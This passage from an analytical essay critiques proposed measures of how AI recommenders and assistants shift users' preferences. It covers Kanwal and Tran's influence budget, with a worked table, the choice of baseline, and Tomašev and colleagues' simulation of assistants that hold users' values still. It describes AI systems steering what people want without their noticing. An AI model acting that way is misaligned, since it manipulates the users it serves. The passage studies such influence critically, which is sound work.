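Someone could object that the model leaves out the difference between Diana and Bob. Perhaps Diana installed the trainer because she wanted help getting off the couch, while Bob never asked to be introduced to conspiracy theories. Diana's wish would be a meta-preference, and Carroll and colleagues agree that their model can't represent such preferences directly. Adding them would distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, but it would help less with Ana, who had no view on how her tastes should change because she didn't expect them to.

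### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will change people and try to limit the amount. They compare a person's expected preferences with the system to her expected preferences under a baseline. Call the distance between the two at time t the gap, Δ(t). A system is acceptable only if

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

where δ is the largest gap allowed at any moment and B is a budget for the whole period.

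Suppose we score how much Ana likes quick entertainment, and the service moves her score one point further from her baseline each month. Let δ be 10 points and B be 40 points.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Total so far | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 | 45 |

Each month's change stays within the first limit, but in the ninth month the total exceeds the budget, so the service fails. Someone worried about small steps would want this result, because it stops a change that looks acceptable at every check.

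Kanwal and Tran describe the first limit as one on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. A service could move Ana from 10 points above her baseline to 10 points below it within a month and pass the check both times. To limit speed, they would have to measure how much her position relative to the baseline changes from one month to the next. Ana's steady drift of one point a month would always pass a speed limit of two points a month, so only the budget would stop it.

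The budget also counts time spent away from the baseline. If the service moved Ana five points in the first month and then never influenced her again, she would still use up five points every month and exceed the budget in the ninth. Any lasting change, even a good one, eventually exceeds a fixed budget. The formula also uses expected preferences, so opposite effects cancel out. A service with an even chance of pushing Ana 10 points towards clips or 10 points away from them would register as having no influence.

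Besides the budget, Kanwal and Tran want people to endorse the change when they look back at the end, and they don't want a system to increase the factual errors that people's preferences rest on. The pill would pass the endorsement condition, which makes the final self the judge, but a pill that changed someone a lot would exceed the budget. Together, the conditions rule out some changes that one alone would allow, though a weak enough pill would pass both the endorsement condition and the budget.

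### Compared with what?

How much a service has changed someone's preferences depends on the baseline. Suppose Ana's liking for woodworking fell from 80 points to 30 over three years of using a video service. Without any video service it would have fallen to 70, because she is older and busier. With only television it would have fallen to 50, and with a rival service to 30. Measured against these baselines, her service caused a drop of 40 points, 20 points or none. If every company may use a similar competitor as its baseline, no company will be found to have influenced anyone.

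The right comparison depends on who is asking. If Ana is deciding whether to cancel, she should compare the service with what she would realistically do instead, which may be to use another service. A government considering whether to regulate all video services should compare them with a world with none, or with very different ones.

Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. Measured against minimal intervention, a useless AI tutor that left its pupils as they would have been without lessons would stay well within its budget. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when a person's existing course is harmful, as with addiction. If an alcoholic would have gone on drinking, a system that helps him stop has moved him a long way from his baseline.

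It can also be hard to define inaction, because a feed has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If they had treated showing clickbait as inaction, showing news would have counted as influence.

### Holding someone still

An engineer alarmed by all this might go back to the idea of serving users only what they wanted on their first day. Ana would get lessons on dovetail joints every evening for the rest of her life. Because the system would never push her towards anything new, it might seem to have no influence on her.

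But suppose that without the system, Ana's tastes would have moved by one point a month as she met new people and got bored with joints. If the system keeps her tastes where they started, the gap between them and her baseline is one point after a month and nine points after nine months. These are the same numbers as in the table, so the system exceeds the same budget in the same month. Ana's preferences haven't moved, but compared with her baseline, something other than Ana has determined where they ended up.

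She may also find this kind of influence harder to notice. Suppose that in the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the world moves one point a month, experience moves her 10 per cent of the way towards it, and the assistant updates its record by 20 per cent of the difference. If the assistant pulls her 10 per cent of the way towards its record each month, she ends up 15 points behind the world. If it pulls her 40 per cent of the way, she ends up 30 points behind. The record is only 5 points behind her in both cases, so the assistant seems to understand her equally well, although the stronger pull holds her back much more.

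Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, large change in the world. People whose assistants had a weak influence on them adapted quickly. Those whose assistants had a strong influence stayed poorly adapted to the new conditions and kept using their assistants, because they and the assistants still agreed with each other.

But "out of step" assumes another standard. In this model, values are better the closer they are to those the social environment rewards. Someone who held on to her belief in equality while her country turned against it would count as badly adapted, and an assistant that helped her do so would count as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. Their results show how keeping people's values from changing affects their ability to adapt, which is worth knowing only if people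 ought to adapt.

The faster updates they recommend would stop the assistant from holding Ana to her earlier wish for a bookcase. But the assistant would then use her newest preferences as its standard, including any she acquired from the video service last month.
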